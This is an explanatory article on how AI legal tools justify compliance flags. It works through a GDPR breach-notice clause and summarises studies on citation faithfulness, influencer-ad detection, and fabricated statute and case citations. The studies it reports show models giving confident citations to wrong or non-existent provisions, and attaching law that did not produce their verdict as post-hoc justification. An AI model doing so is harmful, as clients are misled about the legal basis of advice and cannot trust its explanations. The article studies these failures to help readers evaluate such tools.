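# Explaining AI Compliance Flags to Clients: Legal Citations, Their Faithfulness and Decision Logs

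## Compliance flags, legal citations and two tests of an explanation

A compliance flag is an AI system's warning that a document, act or person may breach a stated rule. The rule may be a statute, an industry code or a company's own policy. The flag usually comes with a reason, which consists of a sentence or two of text and a citation to an authority, meaning the statute, case, regulation or contract clause on which the conclusion rests. Lawyers receive flags when they review contracts, and compliance officers receive them when they check policies and posts. Clients receive them when a law firm or software supplier passes them on.

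Of these readers, the client is the least able to check the result and often has only the citation to go on. How far the client can rely on that citation depends on whether the cited law supports the flag and whether that law played any part in why the system raised it. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Software of this kind is commercially available. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, a product page from the company that makes the Claude models, describes a contract check that marks each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, shows the quoted wording beside the customer's own position, and sends anything that needs sign-off to an approver. Anthropic's *Legal*, a set of commands for in-house lawyers and compliance staff, grades clauses green, yellow or red. Both compare a contract with a "playbook", a company's list of the terms it will accept, so a red mark means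 a departure from company policy and not necessarily a breach of law. A flag that cites a statute needs more support, because it implies a legal problem and not only a departure from policy.

A legal agent is a language model that carries out a legal task in several steps. It typically produces such a flag in four. First, it reads the document and picks out the clauses that matter. Second, it searches a collection of legal texts for relevant provisions and adds the passages it finds to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Third, it decides whether the clause complies. Fourth, it writes the reason, with the citation. Nothing forces the software to follow this order. Language models are trained on a great deal of law and legal commentary, so a model can reach a verdict before the search returns any results.

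### Clause 9.2

Suppose a company hires a supplier to run its payroll. The two sign a data-processing agreement, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires when one organisation handles personal data on behalf of another. Under the GDPR, the company is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is the processor, which acts on the company's instructions. Clause 9.2 of the agreement lets the supplier report a personal data breach to the company "within ten business days" of becoming aware of it. The agent flags the clause as a possible violation of Article 33(2), which requires a processor to notify the controller without undue delay.

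The flag is sound, but it depends on a judgment. Article 33(2), in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the processor to notify the controller "without undue delay after becoming aware" of the breach. It sets no number of days, so somebody has to judge that ten business days, or two calendar weeks, is undue. The European Data Protection Board, the EU body that issues guidance on the GDPR, confirms in its guidelines that the Regulation sets no explicit time limit for processors (EDPB, 2023). It recommends prompt notice, with further details to follow in phases. It adds that the processor need only establish that a breach has occurred before telling the controller, and need not assess the risk to individuals first. A supplier with so little to do before its first message would struggle to justify taking two weeks.

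Clause 9.2 is not at fault merely for naming a period. The law firm BCLP's note *Are you a controller a processor or a joint controller* reports that the EDPB recommends a specific time frame in the contract, such as a number of hours. The clause also doesn't oblige the supplier to wait, so a supplier that reports on the first day complies with both the clause and the Regulation. The flag is therefore worded "possible breach".

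Article 33(1) requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority, the public regulator, without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach. A hurried reader can easily apply the 72 hours to the supplier's duty to notify the controller, because both duties are in the same article and concern the same event, but only the controller's has a number. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide for organisations, states that processors must notify the controller "in a prompt way" and that the 72 hours apply to the notice that goes to the authority.

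A flag that reads "clause 9.2 exceeds the 72-hour limit in Article 33(1)" therefore identifies the right clause but cites the wrong provision. The company may renegotiate the clause to 72 hours and think it has fixed the problem, although Article 33(2) does not guarantee that 72 hours is acceptable. It would also be wrong to assume that a supplier's two-week silence must make the company miss its own deadline. According to the EDPB, the controller should in principle count as "aware" once the processor has informed it, so the company's 72 hours start then. The regulator and the people affected still hear of the breach two weeks late.

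The 72-hour reporting deadline may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reporting only for breaches likely to result in a high risk to individuals. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The 72-hour deadline applies until the law changes.

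### Three ways to attach a citation

Suppose the flag on clause 9.2 correctly cites Article 33(2). The software could have attached that citation in any of three ways. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by when the search takes place.

- **Answer, then search.** The model writes its verdict from what it absorbed in training, and the system afterwards looks for a text that supports the verdict.
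- **Search, answer, search again.** The system retrieves some law and the model writes a verdict with that law in view, but without citations. A second search, independent of the first, then finds something to cite.
- **Search, then answer and cite together.** The model receives the retrieved passages along with an instruction to cite its sources, and writes verdict and citation in one go.

Wallat and colleagues call the first two unfaithful by design. In the first, the model did not have Article 33(2) when it wrote the verdict, so the retrieved text cannot have influenced it. In the second, the law from the first search may well have shaped the verdict, but the citation comes from the second search, which looks for texts that match a finished sentence and has no information about which passages the model relied on. The second search may happen to return the same article, but nothing in the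 design would detect the match.

When the model writes its answer and citation together, the citation may be faithful because the passage was available while it wrote both, but this is not guaranteed. The model may have learned in training that ten business days is too long, written that from memory, and then cited a retrieved passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and they found signs of it in a system of this type when they planted text in its documents. Their diagram of the methods also includes a system with citations that a user could verify, but it shows a question mark in place of the mechanism.

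The finished flag shows none of this, but a firm that buys such a tool can ask the vendor at what point the system searches for the law it cites. The answer alone may show that the citations cannot be faithful.

### Correctness, faithfulness and plausibility

A citation is correct if the source exists and supports the statement attached to it. It is faithful if the source also causally influenced the statement. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Wallat and colleagues, following Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, argue that human ratings should not be used to measure faithfulness, because raters see only the output, and a persuasive output may misdescribe the process that produced it.

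The formal definition is short. In the version that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, first gave, *s* is a statement that the model generated, *A* is the set of documents the system retrieved, and *a* is the document cited. The pair (*s*, *a*) is a faithful citation if all three of these hold:

1. *a* ∈ *A*, that is, *a* was among the retrieved documents;
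2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* causally affected *s*.

The later, published version applies the second and third conditions to the claim underlying the statement, since a cited statement is often only a fragment. For example, in a legal flag, no article of the GDPR supports or contradicts the fragment "too slow", but a lawyer can check the claim "a processor that takes ten business days to notify the controller delays unduly" against Article 33(2).

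Because support is one of the conditions, an incorrect citation can never be faithful in the strict sense. It can still be one that the system really used. If faithfulness stands for the causal condition alone, clause 9.2 yields four cases:

| | The cited text influenced the flag | The cited text did not influence the flag |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited text supports the flag** | The agent retrieves Article 33(2), compares "without undue delay" with ten business days, and cites Article 33(2). | The model condemns the clause because it resembles others that drew criticism in its training data, then attaches Article 33(2) because it fits. |
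| **The cited text does not support the flag** | The agent retrieves Article 33(1), holds the supplier to the 72 hours, and cites Article 33(1). | The model condemns the clause from memory and attaches Article 34(1), which contains the words "without undue delay" but governs the controller's notice to the individuals affected. |

The two cases in the top row produce the same flag with the same citation, word for word, so a reader cannot tell them apart by checking the article against the clause. The Article 34(1) case resembles an example from Wallat and colleagues, in which a model that can already name the capital of Germany cites a document about Berlin's night-life because it contains the word "Berlin". The flag that cites Article 33(1) may well be the most plausible of the four to a lay client, because it contains a number and ten business days is obviously more than 72 hours.

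Causal influence is harder to establish than support. Wallat and colleagues propose two practical conditions for a faithful citation. First, if a tester alters the relevant part of the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as other evidence or its own memory. Second, if the tester adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. Suppose a tester applies the first condition by changing the retrieved copy of Article 33(2) to allow thirty days, and the agent still flags clause 9.2. The retrieved text may not have influenced the original flag, or the agent may have relied on it the first time and on memory the second. Wallat and colleagues judged that existing techniques could not reveal enough of the model's internal workings to distinguish these cases, and they tested only the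 second condition.

### Justification and explanation

A client who asks "why did you flag this?" may want a justification or an explanation. A justification shows that the flag is legally correct, for example by citing the clause and Article 33(2) and saying why two weeks is too long. An explanation, in the narrower sense, identifies what in the contract, the retrieved law or the model's training led the system to raise the flag. It is tested for faithfulness, which means whether it gives the actual cause. One citation often has to serve as both the justification and the explanation.

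The client may not need the second test, since lawyers also find authority after forming a view. An experienced lawyer reads "ten business days", senses at once that it is too long, and opens the Regulation to look for the paragraph that supports this. Few clients would think the advice any worse for it. A court that hears the point argued will ask whether Article 33(2) supports it, and the order in which counsel had the thoughts will not matter. On this view, post-rationalisation is ordinary legal work, and a correct citation is no worse for being found after the conclusion.

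Checking the citation seems to be enough for a company deciding whether to renegotiate clause 9.2. It can read Article 33(2) in a few seconds, and knowing how the model reached its verdict would add nothing. This argument is weaker when the law is harder to check. Wallat and colleagues single out law as a field in which documents are complex and a simple check for correctness may not be enough. A long judgment with several strands of reasoning is harder to check than a one-sentence rule. Even then, proof that the cited text influenced the flag could not replace the check, because a flag can misstate the text that drove it, as happened in the Article 33(1) case.

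A faithful explanation also gives the reader some ability to predict how the system will behave on the next document. Suppose the next agreement has the supplier report a breach "after completing its risk assessment". That clause contains no number, but it conflicts with the EDPB's reading of Article 33(2), under which the processor need not assess risk before giving notice. An agent that applied the words "without undue delay" to clause 9.2 has a fair chance of catching the conflict. An agent that reacted to the phrase "ten business days" will probably miss it, and one that holds suppliers to 72 hours has no figure to compare with that limit. If the Council's 96 hours become law, an agent that works from the retrieved text of Article 33(1) should follow the amendment once the collection is updated, but one that answers from memory may keep applying 72 hours while citing the article that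 now contains a different figure.

The comparison with human lawyers is weakest on whether an explanation carries over to new clauses. A lawyer who can find Article 33(2) and explain why it catches clause 9.2 can presumably apply it to a differently worded clause tomorrow, whether they found the article before or after suspecting a problem. A correct citation doesn't show that a language model can do the same, so this has to be tested. A compliance officer about to run the same agent over four hundred supplier contracts therefore has a reason to care what caused its flags, while a client with a single contract does not have that reason.

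The gain is still limited. The definition requires only that the cited text had some effect on the statement, not that it was the main cause, and one faithful citation on one clause is weak evidence about four hundred others. Wallat and colleagues also suggest that when an answer comes from the model's memory, the system should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. For clause 9.2, the system would mark the flag as the model's own judgment and list Article 33(2) separately as support found afterwards. The decision log, the stored record of the system's inputs, outputs and checks, would show which came first. The lawyer who had a hunch before she opened the Regulation could honestly describe her advice in the same way.

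## Flagging undisclosed advertising under the Dutch Advertising Code

An experiment on Instagram posts gives some evidence of how much the legal text in a model's input contributes to its flags. Companies pay influencers to promote products, and many influencers don't disclose the payment. In the Netherlands, the rules on this come partly from Stichting Reclame Code, an industry body that writes advertising codes and hears complaints. Its staff cannot read every post, and commercial keyword filters return many posts that contain no advertising. A language model could sort the posts, but a body that accuses someone of hidden advertising also has to say which rule the post breaks.

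*Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can both flag undisclosed advertising and explain the flags in legal terms. It gives the same models different amounts of legal information and compares their flags and explanations.

### The posts and the three prompts

The 1,143 posts, all in English, came from influencers on a Dutch public register. They comprised 592 openly disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden advertisements and 424 organic posts, which advertised nothing. Three experts separated the hidden advertisements from the organic posts by hand, with the third deciding whenever the first two did not agree. The first two agreed on 92.6% of the posts, excluding about a tenth that they marked as uncertain. The researchers deleted disclosures such as "#ad" before showing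 the posts to the models, so that every advertisement looked like a hidden one.

The prompts instructed each model to decide whether a post was an advertisement, reasoning step by step and referring to specific articles before answering 1 or 0. One prompt gave only the names of two codes, another gave their full text, and a third added the official explanatory notes.

Article 1 of the general code, Stichting Reclame Code's *Nederlandse Reclame Code* (the Dutch Advertising Code), defines advertising as public and/or systematic commendation, direct or indirect, of goods, services or ideas, by an advertiser or on its behalf. The influencer code, Stichting Reclame Code's *Advertising Code for Social Media & Influencer Marketing (RSM)* (2022), adds the term "relevant relationship", in which the influencer distributes advertising in return for payment or another benefit. Article 3 of the influencer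 code requires the influencer to disclose that relationship.

### Supplying the law barely improved the flags

Gui and colleagues scored the flags mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P, the share of flagged posts that are advertisements) and recall (R, the share of advertisements that the model flags). F1 equals 2PR/(P + R) and ranges from 0 to 1. They also reported results separately for hidden advertisements and for 95 ambiguous posts on which the first two experts had disagreed or been unsure.

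| | Names only | Full text | Text and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, F1 on all posts | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 nano, F1 on all posts | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, F1 on ambiguous posts | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 nano, F1 on ambiguous posts | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hidden advertisements caught | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 nano, hidden advertisements caught | 87% | 79% | 76% |

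A third model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on all posts, slightly below the 0.88 of a simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies. The researchers dropped GPT-4.1 nano from the later stages.

Gemini's results hardly depended on the law, but GPT-5 nano missed about fourteen more of the 127 hidden advertisements with the text and notes than with the names alone. It also cleared slightly more of the organic posts (92% instead of 90%), so the law seems to have made it less likely to flag posts in general. This may be because the definition of a relevant relationship requires a payment or benefit, which captions seldom mention. A model that applied this requirement strictly would clear more posts. Gui and colleagues did not test that explanation.

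A rule with no legal content may be able to reach an F1 of 0.92. Gui and colleagues report that 91% of the disclosed advertisements and 94% of the hidden ones mention another account with an "@" tag, compared with 13% of the organic posts. If their deletions left those tags in place, flagging every post with a tag would give a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.92. The models may not have used this shortcut, but a score that such a rule can match is poor evidence that they applied Article 1.

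### Supplying the law transformed the explanations

To evaluate the explanations, Gui and colleagues sampled 60 posts, 20 of each kind, and used only the two better models. Two research assistants trained in influencer-marketing law rated each explanation's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and marked seven types of error. The ranges below cover both models, and the last column combines the two prompts that included the text of the codes.

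| Error | Meaning | All prompts | Names only | Law supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | The explanation cites no provision | 28.57% | 79–81% | 1–6% |
| Unclear citation | It names articles without showing which code each belongs to | 20.71% | 26–36% | 4–31% |
| Wrong interpretation | The article exists but does not mean what the model claims | 8.57% | 3–17% | 6–11% |
| Mistaken cue | It misreads a tag or hashtag as a sign of advertising, or overlooks a real sign | 7.38% | 3–10% | 4–13% |
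| Fabricated citation | It cites law that is not in the codes | 2.62% | 6–7% | 0–1% |
| Fabricated content | It describes something that is not in the post, such as a brand | 2.38% | 1–3% | 0–7% |
| Contradiction | The reasoning points one way and the answer goes the other | 0.24% | 0% | 0–1% |

The overall 28.57% rate of missing citations averages two very different situations. When the prompt gave only the names of the codes, both models left out citations about four times in five, although the instructions asked for specific articles. When the prompt included the text of the codes, they almost always cited something, and average helpfulness rose from about 3.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4. Adding the official notes did not improve helpfulness further, since Gemini scored 4.37 with or without them and GPT-5 nano fell slightly, from 4.20 to 4.13.

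When the models lacked the text, they usually gave no citation. The assistants found invented law in only 6–7% of the explanations written without it.

Unclear citations were harder to remove, and GPT-5 nano still produced them in 31% of explanations when it had the text and notes. Gui and colleagues give the example of an explanation that relies on "Articles 11 and 3 of the Dutch Advertising Code and RSM". Article 11 of the general code requires advertising to be recognisable, and Article 3 of the influencer code requires disclosure, so both are relevant. But the general code also has an Article 3, which forbids advertising that contravenes the public interest, public order or morality. An influencer who looked up Article 3 in the general code would therefore find the wrong rule for her make-up post.

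These rates are approximate. The two assistants both assessed the explanations for ten of the posts and agreed 89% of the time, but most errors are rare, so they would often agree by chance that an error was absent. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this and ranges from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.37. In the names-only condition, the rates for missing and unclear citations add up to more than 100% for each model, so some explanations must have received both labels, even though an explanation with no citation cannot have an unclear one. Inconsistent labeling cannot explain the fall in missing citations from about 80% to under 6%, but it could explain a difference of a few points between the models.

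The rates for particular kinds of post are based on even fewer cases. Gui and colleagues highlight that mistaken cues reached 28.57% for hidden advertisements, but that was six of 21 explanations from Gemini with the full text. In the other five combinations of model and prompt, the rate was between 0% and 14%.

### A lawyer's reading of four explanations

A senior scholar of Dutch advertising law, who co-authored the paper, read four explanations of two posts, all written with the text and notes available. The scholar judged them comparable to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". All four mentioned Article 1, but none worked through its conditions systematically. Some cited irrelevant provisions. GPT-5 nano, for instance, cited Article 8.4, which lists the information an advertisement must contain when it invites the consumer to buy.

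Working through the conditions in order shows which fact is missing. Gui and colleagues reproduce a caption in which the writer describes a blue smoky-eye look, says it would look stunning on brown eyes, and tags several cosmetics brands. The post is public, cosmetics are goods, and praise for the look may indirectly commend the products. But the caption doesn't show whether she posted on a brand's behalf. An explanation structured this way would end with the need for the regulator to ask whether any of the brands had paid her or sent her free products. If the explanation only listed tags and article numbers and concluded "advertisement", the regulator couldn't see that this was still unknown.

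The research assistants rated explanations from the same prompt highly, with averages of 4.37 for Gemini and 4.13 for GPT-5 nano. The scholar, however, found that the explanations could seem relevant and accurate at first but prove chaotic, incomplete or wrong on closer reading. This contrast is a reason not to treat helpfulness ratings as a measure of legal quality, although four explanations are too few to estimate how often such reasoning fails, and the scholar knew what the study was about.

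### Whether the law influenced the decision

Gui and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on associations from training, because promotional language is common in their training data, rather than simply reading and applying legal norms. The results fit this conclusion, since the text of the codes changed what the models cited far more than it changed which posts they flagged. One would expect this if the models recognised advertising by its style and then added articles to support the flag. Instructing the models to reason first does not rule this out, since a model can already be more likely to give one answer when it starts to write its reasons.

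But the study cannot prove post-rationalisation. Models given the names-only prompt may still have learned the substance of the codes in training without retaining the article numbers. A model that applied the definition it learned in training would flag much the same posts with or without the text. The models' scores also had little room to improve, because they were already close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

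The comparison is also between totals. An F1 of 0.92 under two prompts could come from identical verdicts or from dozens of changed verdicts whose effects on the score cancelled out. GPT-5 nano's declining tendency to flag posts suggests that the law did affect some of its decisions. This would satisfy part of the causal condition for a faithful citation, though the law would also have made the flags less accurate. Gui and colleagues did not run the counterfactual test needed to settle the matter for any one post, which would change the cited law while keeping the post fixed.

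Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to other systems. The models were small, cheap versions used without specialised training, and larger ones might make better use of the text. They also saw only captions, although the clearest sign of sponsorship is often in the photograph or video.

### Naming the right GDPR article in app code

The Dutch task had a yes-or-no answer. More often, a compliance flag has to cite the right provision out of many, as the flag on clause 9.2 must cite Article 33(2) and not 33(1). *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested this on the source code of Android apps. Annotators labelled 1,951 violations of 23 GDPR articles in 15 open-source projects, and the researchers compared eight language models with a rule-based checker, a RAG system and an agent that could look up articles and search the code.

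When methods were given only the offending lines, the article they ranked first was correct up to 61.6% of the time. When they were given the whole file, the best result was 17.4%, from the agent, and the best model without tools reached 11.6%. In a harder task, methods had to identify every article that a piece of code violated. The best macro-F1 on this task was 5.75%. This metric averages the F1 for each article, so rare articles count as much as common ones.

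Retrieval made almost no difference on single lines. The RAG system was right 56.9% of the time, and GPT-4o, the model it was built on, was right 57.5% of the time without retrieval. On whole files, retrieval raised accuracy, but only from 3.9% to 7.3%. This resembles the Dutch result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of providing the law. GPT-4o already had a short description of each article in its prompt, and the RAG system searched a collection that included the benchmark's own labelled examples, so it could retrieve the answers as well as the law. It is surprising that retrieval still didn't help on single lines.

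The answer key has problems too. More than half of the violations come from a single piece of spyware, and four articles account for over 73% of the labels. One published example labels a line that opens the phone's camera as a breach of Article 32, on security, because the code "does not document the processing activities". The GDPR's duty to keep records of processing is in Article 30, so a model that answered 30 would have been marked wrong for citing the better provision.

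*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025), a companion benchmark, found similarly uneven results for six models under Brazilian, Singaporean and Canadian law. Models that could name the right provisions for a piece of code often failed to find that code.

### When the text of the rule does help

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. The researchers used a simple prompt that described only the task and a detailed one that added definitions and the requirements of the relevant GDPR articles. They compared the output with answers they had worked out by hand.

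One task was to check whether a policy contained the disclosures that Article 13 requires when a company collects data directly from people. The more detailed prompt made little difference on this task. GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 94% to 92%, and Gemini's rose from 85% to 90%. Another task also covered Article 14, which applies to data obtained from other sources. The models had to distinguish duties that always apply from those that depend on the circumstances, and to spot a missing legal basis. On this task, the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.2's F1 from 60.4% to 89.4% and Gemini's from 79.1% to 89.9%.

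Aryal and colleagues infer that precise criteria matter more as a task becomes finer and more dependent on context. That would also explain the Dutch result, since a model can recognise an advertisement without a code's definition of one. Clause 9.2 involves both kinds of task. A model trained on enough contracts can recognise that ten business days is slow, but deciding whether the 72 hours bind the supplier or its customer depends on the wording of Article 33. But the detailed prompt also explained the answer categories, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than the law. The study did not score the models' legal explanations.

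The study did check the models' quotations in a separate task, where the models looked for contradictions within each policy and quoted the conflicting sentences. For every model and prompt tested, at least 92% of the quotations matched the policy exactly or nearly so. Yet in the main comparison, at most 26.3% of the contradictions any model reported were real, counting borderline cases as errors. One false alarm involved two genuine sentences from WhatsApp's policy, one naming the company's Irish entity as the service provider for European users and the other directing privacy inquiries to its American entity.

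## Citing statutes from memory: tests on data-protection law and Taiwan's bar exam

In the Dutch experiment, models that were given only the names of the advertising codes usually left the citation out. In other tests, models were much more likely to cite law they had not been given. A chat assistant can cite an article number when an employee asks a question without supplying the law, and a legal agent can do so when it writes its verdict before its search returns. In both cases, the number comes from the model's memory of its training data.

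### The GDPR and its Saudi counterpart

How well models remember a law depends heavily on which law it is. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested three freely available models on the GDPR, which has 99 articles, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which has 43.

The test has 60 questions on each law, all in both Arabic and English. For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a given matter, such as the erasure of personal data. Another 18 name an article and ask the model to confirm what that article governs, and half of these contain a false premise. One asks whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs breach notification, when that article is about data portability, the right to move one's data to another service. The last 18 have no correct article to cite. Some concern Article 32 of the PDPL, which a royal decree has repealed. Models never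 had to guess, because they could always reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure.

| | Responses collected | GDPR, direct questions correct | PDPL, direct questions correct | PDPL, fabricated citations (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 42% |

A citation counts as fabricated here if it points to a wrong, non-existent or repealed article. On the direct questions about the PDPL, 60–77% of responses contained one, so the models mostly guessed when they could have declined. The language of the question made no consistent difference, so asking in English would not reliably help. Alrajeh attributes the gap between the two laws to how much text about each the models saw in training. That is plausible, but nobody measured the training data, and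 comparing two laws cannot rule out other causes.

The models made another kind of mistake on the unanswerable questions. The PDPL leaves some deadlines, including the 72 hours for reporting a breach, to its implementing regulations. When Alrajeh asked which article of the statute sets such a deadline, six of nine responses named one. A flag on a Saudi breach clause could therefore give the right number of hours but cite a statute that doesn't contain it. Two of four responses about the repealed Article 32 described its content as current law.

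Asking the model to confirm its own citation is also a weak check. The models accepted 10 of 52 false premises and confirmed only 58% of the true pairings.

Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned responses because the free services limit daily use. The questions ran in random order, so the missing responses should not favour either law, and the difference between the two laws is too large for missing data to explain. The exact rates for each model are much less certain. For example, Gemini's 40% on the PDPL is probably based on about ten answers. Only one researcher checked the answer key.

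### Why a near miss is hard to spot

Alrajeh also had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 1. They rated 91% of the fabricated citations at 0.8 or higher. Average confidence was 0.95 for correct responses and 0.84 for incorrect ones, so a firm that used confidence to filter out bad citations would have to discard many good ones too.

On PDPL questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, and the most common error was being off by one. The models also overused a few provisions, such as Article 13 on the duty to inform people, which they wrongly cited twelve times.

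A client can catch a citation to "Article 57" of a 43-article law by scrolling to the end. A citation that is off by one is harder to catch, because the cited article exists and, since legislators group related provisions together, probably deals with a related subject. For example, Article 34 of the GDPR comes right after the article that governs clause 9.2. If a flag cited Article 34 instead, a client who opened it would find the words "without undue delay" and might stop checking. To find the mistake, the client would have to check who must notify whom, and a client who can do that reliably has little need for an explanation of the flag.

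### The right answer without the right provision

Alrajeh's direct questions require only the article. A compliance flag also contains a verdict, and Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested whether correct verdicts and correct citations occur together. Liao used 238 four-option questions from Taiwan's bar exam, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Each has a correct option and a governing provision, which Liao took from two commercial solution manuals and checked against the official database of laws. Four models had to reason step by step and choose an option. The prompt did not ask for citations, but most responses contained them.

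Liao scored each response on whether the answer was correct and whether the response cited the governing provision anywhere, giving four possible results. The figures below are percentages of each model's valid responses in criminal law.

| | Right answer, provision cited | Right answer, provision missing | Wrong answer, provision cited | Wrong answer, provision missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
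| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

Between 24.0% and 42.4% of responses gave the right answer without the governing provision, and between 15.2% and 21.7% gave the provision but the wrong answer. Of Gemma's correct answers, 66% lacked the provision (42.4/(21.6 + 42.4)), but would have received full credit if only the answers were marked. In civil law, the share of correct answers without the provision was higher for every model and reached 95% for LLaMA.

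"Provision missing" includes responses that cited nothing, which a client might not mind. But in criminal law, 18–27% of all responses gave the right answer and cited only provisions other than the governing one. Counting the citations would not reveal this problem. In civil law, Gemma's responses with citations averaged 2.34 citations when they included the governing provision and 2.27 when they did not.

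On one civil-law question, Gemma chose the correct option in all five runs but never cited the governing Article 1146 of the Civil Code. It produced fifteen other citations, and most pairs of runs had none in common. A firm can easily test a new tool for this problem by submitting the same clause several times and comparing the citations. If the verdict stays the same while the articles change, the articles probably did not produce the verdict. Stable citations would prove little, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

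### Permission to leave the number out

Liao then added one sentence to the civil-law prompt, telling the models that they could reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. Before the change, Gemma, LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini cited an article in 70.7% to 89.7% of their responses. Afterward, they did so in about 5%, and their accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points.

These three models could evidently choose an answer without writing down an article number. Before the change, only 8–11% of their civil-law responses included the governing provision, so most of the citations that disappeared were probably wrong. Most of the responses without a number still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code".

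Qwen behaved differently: its citation rate fell from 96.4% to 57.3%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. It was also much better at naming the governing provision when Liao asked for it directly, succeeding 42% of the time in civil law, compared with 5–7% for the other three models. A model that knows more law may have good reason to keep more of its citations, but Liao did not check whether the ones Qwen kept were correct.

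Like the Dutch experiment, this one compares only totals, and it does not show what happened inside the models. The result is still useful to a client because a vendor can add such a sentence to its own prompt in a minute, and it is more honest to write "this notice period looks too long under the GDPR; provision not confirmed" in a flag than to guess an article.

### Newer models and open questions

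Liao acknowledges three weaknesses in the study. A model can pick the right option by eliminating the others, without finding the rule. The scoring accepts only one governing provision, although others may also be relevant. None of the four models was among the most capable reasoning models of 2026. The first weakness has little bearing on the responses that cited the right provision but chose the wrong option. The other two could change the results considerably.

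A larger test from November 2026 partly answers them. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions from decided Thai cases, without multiple-choice options. When the models answered from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The worst open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited.

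The models still had difficulty choosing the right section. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the cited sections with those the court had relied on, the large providers' models scored an F1 of only 0.26 to 0.60. Some of this shortfall may be harmless. In a separate run with a search tool, these models found most of the court's sections but added many others, some of which a lawyer might accept, so the objection about alternative provisions applies here too.

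Models from 2025 did worse on Taiwanese law. In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts of 535 criminal cases and asked for the applicable provisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 5.7% of its citations in the criminal cases matched the judgment. Another 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist, and 70.2% were to real provisions that did not apply. The match had to be exact, so some of that 70.2% may have been nearly correct.

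Models have improved since then partly because they remember the text itself better. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to recite German statutory provisions and scored the overlap with the official wording from 0 to 100. On the provisions that German courts cite most, Claude Opus 5 scored 90 and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16. A client who hears only that a tool "uses Claude" therefore learns very little about its citations.

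### Case law

A case citation is harder to recall than an article number because it combines party names with a volume, a series of law reports and a page. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) contains about 24,000 test items built from 1,000 US judicial opinions. In the hardest tasks, a model read a legal question based on an opinion and had to name the authorities the court had cited. None of the 21 models scored above 7 out of 100.

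The benchmark's "misleading answer rate" is the share of low-scoring responses that name a specific case or citation instead of declining to answer. It exceeded 94% for 20 of the 21 models. Telling three open models not to guess reduced the rate by 37, 20 and 2 percentage points, but did not make their citations more accurate.

A court's list of citations is one of many that could support an argument, and a model that named different but suitable cases would score zero, so these scores do not mean that 93% of the citations were invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) let eight generations of ChatGPT models choose their own cases while drafting court documents, then checked whether those cases existed under the names given. The best version of GPT-4o fabricated 1.23% of its case citations and the later GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%, so newer models are not always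 better. Neither study covers the models of late 2026.

Chen, Yin and Zhou also conclude that models find it easier to check a citation than to produce one, but their marking scheme makes this doubtful for errors in volume and page numbers. A model that called every citation wrong and never supplied a correction would score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

### Looking up every provision before display

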